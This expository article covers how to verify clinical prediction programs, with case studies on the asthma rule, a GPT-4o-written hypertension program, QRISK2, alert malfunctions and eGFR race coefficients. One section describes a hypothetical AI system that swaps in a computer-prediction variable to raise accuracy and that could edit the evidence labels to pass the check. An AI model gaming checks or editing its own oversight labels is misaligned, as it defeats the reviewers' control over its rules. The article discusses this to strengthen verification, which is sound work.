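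A surprising line may still be correct. FEAT's calcium rule puzzled its makers because no clinical standard for resistant hypertension mentions calcium. Cava Lab's *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension* (2023) describes how they applied SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method, to their own readable model and found that the rule identified only a small number of patients as positive. They then checked the records and found that the odds of having a high maximum calcium level were 4.4 times as great for patients with resistant hypertension as for the others. High levels were also more common in patients with more days of prescriptions for thiazide diuretics or beta-blockers, two types of blood pressure drug.

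Diuretics can disturb the body's control of calcium. Records don't show whether a patient took the prescribed pills, so Cava Lab suggests that high calcium may be a sign that the patient is taking them. Overactive parathyroid glands, which raise calcium and often occur with hypertension, could explain other cases. The number of blood tests may also matter, because the feature is the highest calcium value on file and people who have more tests are more likely to have at least one high result.

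Reading the model raised the question, but the researchers needed more data and some pharmacology to find a plausible answer, which they still present as a suspicion.

### The asthma rule

The best-known fault found by reading a clinical model concerns asthma. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One of its papers, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, describes training a rule learner for this decision. Accuracy alone was a poor guide because sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so the researchers gave the two errors different costs.

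*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on data from 14,199 adults already admitted to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. When each model classified the same share of patients as likely survivors, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The differences were larger on another of the project's data sets, where a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

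*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) says that the rule learner, on one of these data sets, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's abstract for an AAAS talk, says the team asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals would have admitted most of these patients immediately, possibly even to intensive care. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

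Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but intensive care lowers this to 8%, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on these patients' records would learn that asthma is protective. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to send home, it would deny patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The team could delete the rule from the rule set. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and there were ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without those patients. But the team decided against using the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but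 as a single weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

A positive weight for asthma needs a value, however, and nobody can estimate it from these records because none of the patients stayed at home. Deleting the asthma term still leaves information about asthma in the data, which include wheezing and a count of each patient's diseases that includes asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on the 14,199 patients. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It found the asthma pattern again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause and said they would remove or edit these terms if further investigation confirmed it. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) similarly argues that readable rule sets can expose hidden biases, and that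 people may be able to edit the rules to remove them.

### What the readers had to know already

Anyone can find the asthma rule suspicious, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treated these patients. None of the model's 46 inputs covered treatment. The doctors based their explanation on experience and qualified it with "probably", but the 2015 paper states it as fact.

Readers also had to know what the model was for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care. The same model needs repair before doctors use it to choose care. The code would be identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from the code alone whether the asthma rule is a fault.

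Other curves made sense only to someone who knew how the hospitals' data had been prepared. The database recorded both missing and normal values as 0, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. The model linked a blood urea of 0 to lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. Caruana advises treating sudden jumps at round numbers with suspicion, because they almost always come from human habits or policies.

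The hypertension team has noticed the potassium step and guessed at its cause, which is about as far as the pneumonia team had got before it asked the doctors. Someone who knows how the clinics prescribe potassium supplements might be able to check that guess.

### How many faults readers miss

Anecdotes about faults that people caught don't show how many they missed. In experiments published in 2021 by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model made the same predictions for everyone, but only some participants could see how it worked. Those who could were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

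These participants judged one price at a time rather than searching a model for faults before anyone used it. The result is therefore more relevant to a doctor who sees the program's steps next to every alert than to a reviewer who has hours to study the code. It suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on doctors to catch errors just because the logic is on the screen.

Studies of spreadsheets resemble the reviewer's task more closely. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had students search a spreadsheet for planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If students missed errors independently of one another, three of them would be expected to find about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer, so some errors are probably hard for everyone to see.

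Reviewers also miss errors in AI-written code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's models caught more bugs in such code than contractors paid to review it. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a model did this less often than the model alone. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so asking one to inspect a clinical program is an easy extra check. But a bug is a departure from what the programmer intended, so a search for bugs could miss a problem like the asthma rule, which accurately summarized the data.

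The people who make a program can misread it too. Aldeia and colleagues write that the potassium step compensates for possible false negatives by reducing the probability. They presumably meant false positives, because a false negative is a patient with the condition whose score is already too low, and reducing it further can't help.

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose one finds six faults and the other finds five, with three faults on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's faults, so may have found about half of all the faults, which would put the total at about ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

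## Checking that the code does what was intended

Two careful reviewers can only estimate how many faults they have missed, but for some kinds of fault, a computer can show that none are left. Verification means showing that a program does what its specification says. For a program as short as the hypertension example, it can cover every possible patient.

The closest thing the hypertension program has to a specification is its prompt. According to the prompt, GPT-4o was to write a function that returns a probability for each patient, with resistant hypertension defined as repeated high readings while taking three or more drugs, or repeated visits while taking four or more. A tester can derive at least two requirements from this, and the program violates both: every output should lie between 0 and 1, and patients who meet the definition should score higher than patients who don't.

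### Why reading is not a substitute

A doctor reading for the medical logic could go through the code several times and miss a fault that shows up as soon as a computer runs it. For example, Python can't run the hypertension program as printed. The first line groups all the inputs under one name, `features`, but later lines use separate names, such as `mean_diastolic`, that the function never defines. Aldeia and colleagues tidied the code for publication, so the version they tested presumably worked.

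In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) write rules for picking out genetic variants that might explain a patient's disease. To make a small decision tree easier to follow, they rewrite it as a list of rules in which the first match decides, and they present the two as equivalent. Both versions use five yes-or-no conditions, and they disagree on one of the 32 possible combinations. In that case, the variant is rare and disables a gene that isn't known to be sensitive to such damage, and no database entry lists it as harmful, but it scores high on REVEL, a tool that predicts harm. The tree excludes this variant, while the list includes it. This combination may seldom occur, because REVEL was designed for a different type of variant. But even though both versions are short and readable, the difference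 is easy to miss without trying all 32 combinations.

### Tests on chosen patients

The simplest tool is the unit test, which runs the program on one input and compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand. The invented patient from the first section would make a good test input, with an expected score of 0.3285. The test should allow a tiny difference between the two scores, because computers store most decimals only approximately.

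Each test covers only one route through the program. This patient never triggers the points for diastolic pressure, the subtraction or the low-pressure step, so if a programmer mistyped −0.16 as −1.6, her test would still pass. The expected answers should come from the specification, because a test whose answers were copied from the program's own output can show only that the program hasn't changed.

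Boundary tests use values below, above and exactly at each threshold, where programmers often confuse "more than" with "at least". For example, if a patient's systolic pressure is 140 at every visit, all her readings count as high, because high readings start at 140. But she gets no points for her mean pressure, because that step requires a mean of more than 140. This inconsistency may be harmless, but it is probably unintended.

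Missing values need their own tests. Aldeia and colleagues replaced each missing value with the median for that feature, so their program was never run on one. In a hospital's live system, a missing mean pressure might instead reach the program as Python's "not a number" value. Python treats every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with this value as false, so instead of using the median, the program would give the patient neither the points for high pressure nor the reduction for low pressure, and no error message would appear. If the missing value arrived as `None`, Python's other common empty value, the program would stop.

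### When a complete check is possible

Tests like these don't check the code on most patients. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it can ever misbehave. Rice's theorem applies to any question about what programs do when they run, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

The argument is short if the question is whether a program ever returns a negative number:

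1. Suppose a checker could always answer this question.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then returns −1.
3. The new program returns a negative number only if P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible.

The theorem is about all programs taken together, so it doesn't prevent us from checking a simple one completely. The hypertension program has no loops and always finishes. Its inputs can take a huge number of values, but it only compares them with thresholds. A patient with a mean systolic pressure of 141 gets the same score as one with 190 if their other features are the same. A tester therefore needs only one patient for each possible combination of true and false conditions in the program.

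The code that prepares the features is harder to check. It has to handle any number of readings and prescriptions per patient, so no short table can cover every possible record.

### The 120 possible cases

The program has eight yes-or-no conditions, if the potassium step and the low-pressure step count as one each. Eight conditions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but some of these contradict themselves:

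| Conditions | Why some combinations are impossible | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| At least two high readings on three drugs; more than five high readings on three drugs | Anyone with more than five has at least two | 3 of 4 |
| Mean diastolic above 80; mean systolic above 140; mean below 130 over 75 | A patient with low averages can't meet either of the first two | 5 of 8 |
| At least two visits on four or more drugs; more than five high readings on two drugs; potassium supplement and low potassium diagnosis | None are impossible | 8 of 8 |

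This leaves 3 × 5 × 8 = 120 cases, and a computer can score them all in well under a second. Eight of them have a negative "probability".

They can also be found by hand. A score can fall below zero only through the subtraction of 0.16 for more than five high readings on two drugs, which tuning had changed from an addition. Either of the program's two main conditions adds more than that (0.31 or 0.28), so the patient must meet neither. Points for both high mean pressures would add 0.19, which is also enough to keep the score positive. Four pressure patterns remain, each with or without the potassium step:

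| Mean pressure | Score without the potassium step | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high nor low enough to count, such as 135 over 78 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Below 130 over 75 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Only diastolic above 80 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Only systolic above 140 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The table also shows a second fault. The potassium step should lower the score, but these patients' scores are negative, so multiplying them by 0.45 brings them closer to zero and raises them. The low-pressure step has the same fault.

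A patient who has had six high readings, takes two blood pressure drugs and has a mean pressure of 135 over 78 scores −0.16. Someone who has never had a high reading or taken a blood pressure drug can score 0, so the program ranks the patient with poorly controlled pressure below the healthy one. If the system only compares scores with a cutoff, it flags neither person and nobody will notice the error. If it displays the score as a percentage, a doctor will see a risk of −16%.

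The 120 cases can also test the second requirement. In 100 of them, the patient meets at least one of the program's two main conditions, which are its version of the definition in the prompt. A patient who meets neither can score up to 0.19 just for a mean pressure above 140 over 80, even if never prescribed a blood pressure drug. In 33 of the 100 cases, the score is below 0.19. For example, a patient with two high readings on three drugs, a mean of 135 over 78 and the potassium step scores 0.14.

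These are combinations, not patients, and some may be very rare. A failure of this requirement is also not necessarily a fault, because the physicians who assigned the labels read the charts and may have had good reasons to reject patients who met the simple definition. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which of the 33 cases identified in the table are acceptable.

### Why the ranking scores gave no warning

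Adding 0.16 to every output would remove all the negative scores without changing AUPRC or AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. The optimizer used only AUPRC, so it did not penalize negative scores.

A program can miss far more cases even when its ranking measures barely change. Between the program's first and second drafts, AUROC stayed at 0.91 and AUPRC rose from 0.54 to 0.56, but the share of cases that the program missed rose from 9.8% to 84.1%. The second draft had halved many of the scores, which pushed most of the cases below the cutoff without much changing their order.

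Setting negative scores to zero would be an easy fix, but it would change the ranking slightly, because the eight cases affected would tie with the four that already score 0. The researchers would then have to measure the program's performance again. They could also rerun the tuning with the sign of every weight fixed.

### Constraint solvers

Each new independent condition doubles the number of combinations. Twenty conditions give about a million, which a computer can still check easily. Sixty give more than 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a million per second would take over 36,000 years.

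A constraint solver can often avoid going through cases one at a time. The tester gives it the program, translated into equations and inequalities, and a question such as "Is there a patient whose score is below zero?" The solver eliminates large groups of cases at once. If such a patient exists, it produces an example, perhaps someone who takes two drugs and has six high readings and a mean of 135 over 78. If it establishes that no such patient exists, it has proved that no possible patient can score below zero. It also detects contradictions without the tester's help, such as a number that would have to be both more than five and less than two. Microsoft's Z3 is a widely used constraint solver.

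Solvers are particularly useful for checking edits. The tester asks the solver for a patient who gets different scores from the old and new versions. If someone deleted the line that caps the hypertension score at 1.0, the solver would find no such patient, because no score gets that high. If the tester compared the genetic decision tree with its rewritten list, the solver would find the one combination of inputs for which they give different results.

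A solver can also handle programs whose output varies continuously. FEAT's model has five yes-or-no conditions and one numeric feature multiplied by a weight, so a complete table would have 32 rows, each containing a formula instead of a score.

### Languages that restrict the evidence

All these tools check what a program computes. A rule can compute exactly what its author intended and still rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Older languages for clinical rules, such as Arden Syntax and Clinical Quality Language, check that a rule is well formed and, for instance, doesn't treat text as a number. Bouzinier and colleagues add a check on the evidence a rule relies on.

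The AnFiSA system has a dictionary that classifies more than 100 variables by purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method. Each rule can carry labels, called meta-predicates, that specify what kind of evidence it should use. Before a rule runs on any data, the software compares the rule's labels with the dictionary entries for its variables.

One example is a rule that selects genetic variants listed as disease-causing in a medical database. The rule's labels require clinical evidence. Suppose an AI system finds it can improve accuracy by replacing the database entry with the output of PolyPhen, a program that predicts whether a variant is damaging. The new rule still looks reasonable, but the dictionary classifies PolyPhen as a computer prediction, so the software rejects the change.

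The check is weaker than this example suggests, because it accepts a rule if *at least one* variable matches each label. If the AI system had kept the database entry and added "or PolyPhen predicts damage", the rule would have passed. Bouzinier and colleagues chose the lenient version because many existing rules mix different kinds of evidence, and a strict version would reject too many. They have not yet implemented labels that forbid a variable, such as a patient's postal code. They acknowledge that a rule with the wrong threshold also passes. The AI system must not be able to edit the labels, or it could change them to fit the new rule.

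The dictionary also depends on people agreeing on how to classify each variable. The paper itself gives the method for a variant's population frequency as "Experimental, Other" in a worked example and as "Statistical Genetics Evidence" in a list of sample entries. A rule labeled with one would fail the check if the dictionary contained the other.

AnFiSA handles only yes-or-no decisions, so it couldn't run the hypertension program, but a hospital could apply the same idea by classifying each feature as a measurement, a prescription or a diagnosis code, and requiring every rule about low potassium to use a measurement. The program's potassium step would fail this check because it relies on a prescription and a diagnosis code. GPT-4o also had access to a count of low potassium test results, but the final program doesn't use it.

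### Automatic checks on AI-written rules

Medical Heuristic Learning, in which a language model repeatedly revises a program, automatically checks that each new version has the right version number and function name, is valid Python with no undefined names, and loads. The check for undefined names would probably have caught the problem in the printed hypertension program.

Xu and colleagues state that these checks don't cover every path through the code, every reference to a feature, or whether the medical reasons are correct. Unchecked feature references matter because the programs look up each feature by a text label, and a misspelled label is still valid Python. The mistake may not cause an error until the program runs that line for a patient. If that happens for only one patient in a thousand, the program could run for weeks before it fails. Because the method produces short rule programs,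 it would often be practical to add a complete set of cases like the 120 above.

Xu and colleagues also argue that repeated runs on patient data protect against medical claims the language model has made up, because an implausible threshold will usually cause visible errors. This is reasonable for rules that apply to many patients. But a bad threshold that affects three of 3,000 training patients can add at most three errors, which are easy to overlook among hundreds of others. The first version in their case study wrongly flagged about 85% of the people without the condition, yet it passed all the automatic checks.

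Little direct evidence exists on how often AI-written clinical programs contain coding faults. Aldeia and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that some of their generated programs assigned random weights to the features, so the same patient could get a different score on each run. Others imported machine-learning software and tried to train a classifier without any labels. These faults were more common when GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote a program in a single attempt, and the feedback loop made them much rarer. Both models are old, and newer ones write much better code.

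Such faults are also easy to detect. A developer can run the program twice on the same patients and compare the scores, and can reject any program that imports outside software. A language model could write the other tests too, but if the same model wrote the program and supplies the expected answers, both may contain the same error about the definition.

### The QRISK2 error

A program can pass all these checks and still give wrong answers because of the data it receives. This happened in Britain with QRISK2, a formula that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. General practitioners use it to decide whom to offer statins. The company TPP had built it into its medical records software, SystmOne, which could fill in a patient's details automatically.

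Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives TPP's account of what went wrong. Some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and there were mistakes in translating QRISK2's codes for medical conditions into the different codes used by SystmOne. The calculator could therefore miss a diagnosis in a patient's record. TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

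Pulse's *In full*, which reprints NHS England's letter to doctors, reports that the error was discovered in April 2016 and that scores as far back as 2009 might be wrong. The formula was correct. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score, as did those who used the online version. Comparing typed and automatic scores for enough patients could have revealed the error years earlier.

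Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported that the tool had overestimated some patients' risk and underestimated others', but judged the overall danger low. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that TPP disabled the calculator at the regulator's direction. Most of the errors were small, and the main concern was patients whose scores fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. The threshold for statins was 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards.

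Correcting the scores didn't fully undo the damage. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a change in score could reflect the error, the passage of time or both. Some patients were taking statins although their new score was below 10%. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without it.

### Alerts that failed silently

American hospitals have had similar problems with much simpler rules. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the scale of each fault by comparing the number of alerts with the number they would have expected from normal periods:

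| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed |
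| All reminders | A software upgrade included a clean-up of the code that nobody expected to affect alerts | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | A separate drug classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so fewer patients were affected than these numbers suggest.

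Users quickly reported the extra alerts. The upgrade had produced reminders to order a mammogram and a Pap smear for a two-month-old boy, for example. Missing alerts were harder to notice. The amiodarone fault was discovered only because one of the researchers was demonstrating the alert and it failed to appear. The fault had no effect at first and then developed slowly, because existing patients kept the old code in their records and the alert applied only after a year on the drug.

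Anyone who read the rule behind the lead alert could have seen that it checked whether a two-year-old smoked, but nobody had a reason to read it. The researchers suspect that the person who edited it meant to change a different rule and then tested only that other rule. They recommend testing all existing rules after any change (regression testing) and having someone other than the rule's author do it.

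These problems also occur outside Boston. In the same study, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their organizations had experienced at least one malfunction, though the sample was small and not representative. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) later described 68 cases from 14 American sites. In 37 of them the rule was faulty from the day it went live, and in the other 31 it worked at first and broke later. The most common causes were mistakes in building the rule (14 cases) and in designing it (11), followed by new codes and software defects (10 each).

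Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and testing found only five. The researchers generally left out faults that hospitals had caught and fixed before a rule went live, so the low count doesn't show that testing is ineffective. Still, many faults got past whatever testing the hospitals had done. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in 2025, still lists faulty logic, incorrect medical content and software releases among the causes of malfunctions.

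The hypertension program would be vulnerable to several of these faults, because three of its features depend on counting a patient's blood pressure drugs correctly. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involved how a drug enters the body. A common cause was a rule whose drug list included forms that don't reach the rest of the body. For example, some eye drops for glaucoma contain a beta-blocker, a type of drug that doctors also prescribe as a tablet for high blood pressure. If the feature code counted the drops, a patient on three blood pressure drugs would appear to be on four, and after two visits the program would add 0.28 to the score.

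A hospital could watch for such faults by tracking how many patients meet each of the program's eight conditions. But the program's counts are running totals for the whole record, so if the pharmacy changed a drug's code, the old entries would hide the problem for a long time, as they did with amiodarone. Counting only each month's new readings, visits and prescriptions would reveal the problem much sooner.

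## Checking that the rules are right about patients

A program can still be wrong about patients after a hospital has fixed every fault that tests and solvers can find. These tools compare the code with what its developers intended, which may itself be wrong or based on unusual patients. Clinical validation means showing on patient data that a program's outputs are accurate and useful.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

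American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It predicted future health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At any risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

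Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, costs $6,000. A program that predicts these exact amounts makes no errors when cost is the label. Comparing accuracy by race wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out.

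A finished program's code doesn't show which label it was trained on. A reader might guess the label from an output called "predicted cost", but not from one called "risk score". Finding the bias requires comparing patients with the same score on a second measure of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that a sample this small is enough to pick the least biased label.

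The inputs also matter when the label is biased, which is the subject of *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. For example, past spending predicts future spending well partly because unequal access to care affects both.

The hypertension program has a better label, a physician's reading of the chart, but a second reader checked only the unclear cases. If the first physician was confident and wrong, the program was trained on the mistake and scored as correct for repeating it. Having a second physician independently read a random sample of the charts would show how often this happened. The screening is also meant to find primary aldosteronism, which is treatable, but the label records only who has resistant hypertension. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that the program finds the treatable disease.

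Very high accuracy can be a sign of a poor label. *Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic‑Gated Operators*, which builds thresholds with units into formulas, used composite risk scores as labels. An Explainable Boosting Machine reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on all three health data sets. The researchers think this is probably because the scores were calculated from the same measurements that the models received as inputs. A model can reach such high accuracy by rediscovering the formula for the score, without learning anything new about patients.

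### A sample unlike the clinic's patients

The hypertension study included only adults with at least five outpatient visits, spread over at least three different years between 2007 and 2017. The program therefore learned from people who see doctors regularly, and its main rules count visits and readings. A new patient on three drugs with a single, very high reading can score at most 0.19. Readers can see from the code that the rules depend on a patient's history, but they would need results for new patients to know how many cases the program misses for this reason.

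The program's potassium step lowers the score for low potassium, even though low potassium was a sign of resistant hypertension in this sample. In Aldeia and colleagues' table, 73 of the 172 patients with hypertension and unexplained low potassium (42%) also had resistant hypertension, compared with 103 of the other 1,027 patients (10%).

Both can be right, because the step comes after the program has counted drugs and high readings. Among patients with the same total at that point, those with low potassium could still be less likely to have the condition. The physicians' label also differs from the program's criterion, which requires both a supplement prescription and a diagnosis code. Someone with the data could group patients by their total before the step, then compare the share of cases among those who meet the potassium criterion and those who don't. They should leave out the patients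 whom expert rules had added to the sample.

### Same ranking, different risks

A program is calibrated if its outputs match how often the condition occurs. Of the patients who get an output of 0.20, about 20% should have it. Here are two invented programs that sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three groups:

| Group | Patients | Patients with the condition | Output of program A | Output of program B |
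|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 14 (2%) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| High | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Both programs have an AUROC of 0.87 because they rank the patients in the same order. But A's outputs add up to 114 expected cases, the true number, while B's add up to 260. If a hospital tests everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, it will test 100 people using A and 300 using B. A doctor using B would tell patients in the middle group that they have a 50% chance of having the disease, when only 20% of them have it.

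The Brier score does reflect the difference. It is the average squared gap between the output and the truth, which is 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. A scores 0.070 and B scores 0.101.

Reading the code can expose an impossible probability, such as a negative one, but not whether 0.33 should have been 0.15. Aldeia and colleagues report no measure of calibration. A developer could replace each range of scores with the share of patients in it who had the condition, but those shares would be too high for an ordinary clinic, because the test set had a prevalence of 24%, not the 7.5% assumed for primary care. If patients with and without the condition otherwise look the same in both places, the odds change in proportion:

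odds in the clinic = odds in the test set × (0.075 / 0.925) / (0.24 / 0.76)

If half the test patients in a range of scores had the condition, their odds of having it were 1. For clinic patients in the same range, the odds are about 0.26, which is a risk of about 20%. The hospital would still need to check this estimate against its own charts.

### Gaps between groups of patients

The hypertension program uses neither race nor sex. Aldeia and colleagues tested it separately on six groups of held-out patients:

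| Group | Patients | Cases | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 70 | 26 | 0.822 | 0.929 |
| Black men | 37 | 13 | 0.862 | 0.917 |
| White women | 97 | 17 | 0.824 | 0.966 |
| White men | 69 | 15 | 0.903 | 0.981 |
| Other women | 16 | 1 | 0.456 | 0.965 |
| Other men | 11 | 1 | 0.329 | 0.823 |

We can learn almost nothing from the last two rows, since each depends on where the program ranked a single patient. Among the four larger groups, which ones the program performs worst for depends partly on the measure. AUPRC was lowest for Black women and White women, but AUROC was lowest for Black men and Black women.

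Differences in prevalence may explain some of the gap in AUPRC between White women and White men, because 18% of the women and 22% of the men had the condition. They can't explain the result for Black women, whose prevalence of 37% was the highest of any group and should have raised their AUPRC.

The groups are small, so chance could explain much of these differences. If the program caught 14 of the 17 White women with the condition at some cutoff, the 95% confidence interval for its recall in that group would run from about 57% to 96%. A hospital also needs to know the recall, false alarm rate and calibration for each group at the cutoff it plans to use, and the table doesn't include these.

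The researchers suspect bias in the training and test data more than bias in GPT-4o. They also note that men and women use health care differently, which matters for a program that counts visits and readings. They suggest considering race and sex when choosing which misclassified patients to show GPT-4o. AgentScore, which builds one-point checklists, has no fairness constraints either, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call for checking each group separately.

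### The race coefficient in the kidney equation

A program that leaves out race can still work less well for some people than for others. For decades, doctors used a formula that explicitly included race to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. GFR is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that comes mostly from muscle.

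The first widely used eGFR equation, published in 1999, included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average, and its later form raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). The 2009 equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

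An American patient can start collecting waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20. Suppose a White patient's estimate is 18. A Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level would have an estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and could not start collecting time until their kidneys got worse.

Critics of the coefficient argued that race is a social category and that the muscle explanation was a misconception. They could also cite the measurements in HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race*, which reports that the older equation overestimated measured GFR by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others.

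Defenders replied that removing race would create new errors. The creatinine equation without race, published in 2021, underestimates GFR in Black people and overestimates it in others. *Race genetic ancestry and estimating kidney function in CKD* tried to make up for the missing term with body composition and urinary creatinine, but this did not eliminate the errors. The result complicates both sides' arguments, because it suggests that the coefficient was correcting for something real that muscle did not fully explain.

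The same study found that estimates from cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were similarly accurate without a race term. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021) found that, among equations without race, those using both creatinine and cystatin C gave the best results. Using both avoids much of the dispute but requires another laboratory test.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended removing race from eGFR calculations, which estimate kidney function. From January 2023 the transplant network required hospitals to credit Black patients for the waiting time they had lost, a policy described in HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. At the Chicago center that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 Black candidates gained time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median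 of 1.7. Another 104 gained none because the center couldn't find the necessary old laboratory results.

Nationally, more than 21,000 candidates had gained time by June 2025, according to the medical reference service epocrates, which summarized a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The study linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. HCPLive (2026) reports that deceased-donor transplants did not change significantly for the other candidates.

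A lower estimate can also do harm, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Simply deleting the race term from the 2009 equation raised the number of patients who would be ineligible or need a dose adjustment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The effects look small in other settings. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found little change in diabetes drug dosing with the 2021 equation. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the 2021 equation barely changed who was classified as having kidney disease among 21,617 people in Amsterdam.

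Doctors could read the coefficient for two decades, which made it possible to object to it. Determining the size of the errors required measured GFR from both groups. Even with those data, people had to decide whether delaying a transplant is worse than giving too little chemotherapy.

### Learned thresholds and guideline thresholds

Comparing a program's thresholds with those in medical guidelines is a cheaper check, since it needs no patients. *Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic‑Gated Operators* did this for 13 thresholds learned from two intensive care databases (MIMIC-IV and eICU) and an American health survey. Four were within 10% of the guideline value, and seven were within 20%. Some examples:

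| Measurement | Learned threshold | Guideline threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose, survey | 99 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL | 1% |
| Waist, survey | 92.7 cm | 88 cm | 5% |
| Mean arterial pressure, MIMIC-IV | 69.9 mmHg | 65 mmHg | 8% |
| Oxygen saturation, eICU | 76% | 92% | 17% |
| Lactate, eICU | 2.52 mmol/L | 2.0 mmol/L | 26% |
| Triglycerides, survey | 29.9 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL | 80% |
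| Lactate, MIMIC-IV | 4.72 mmol/L | 2.0 mmol/L | 136% |

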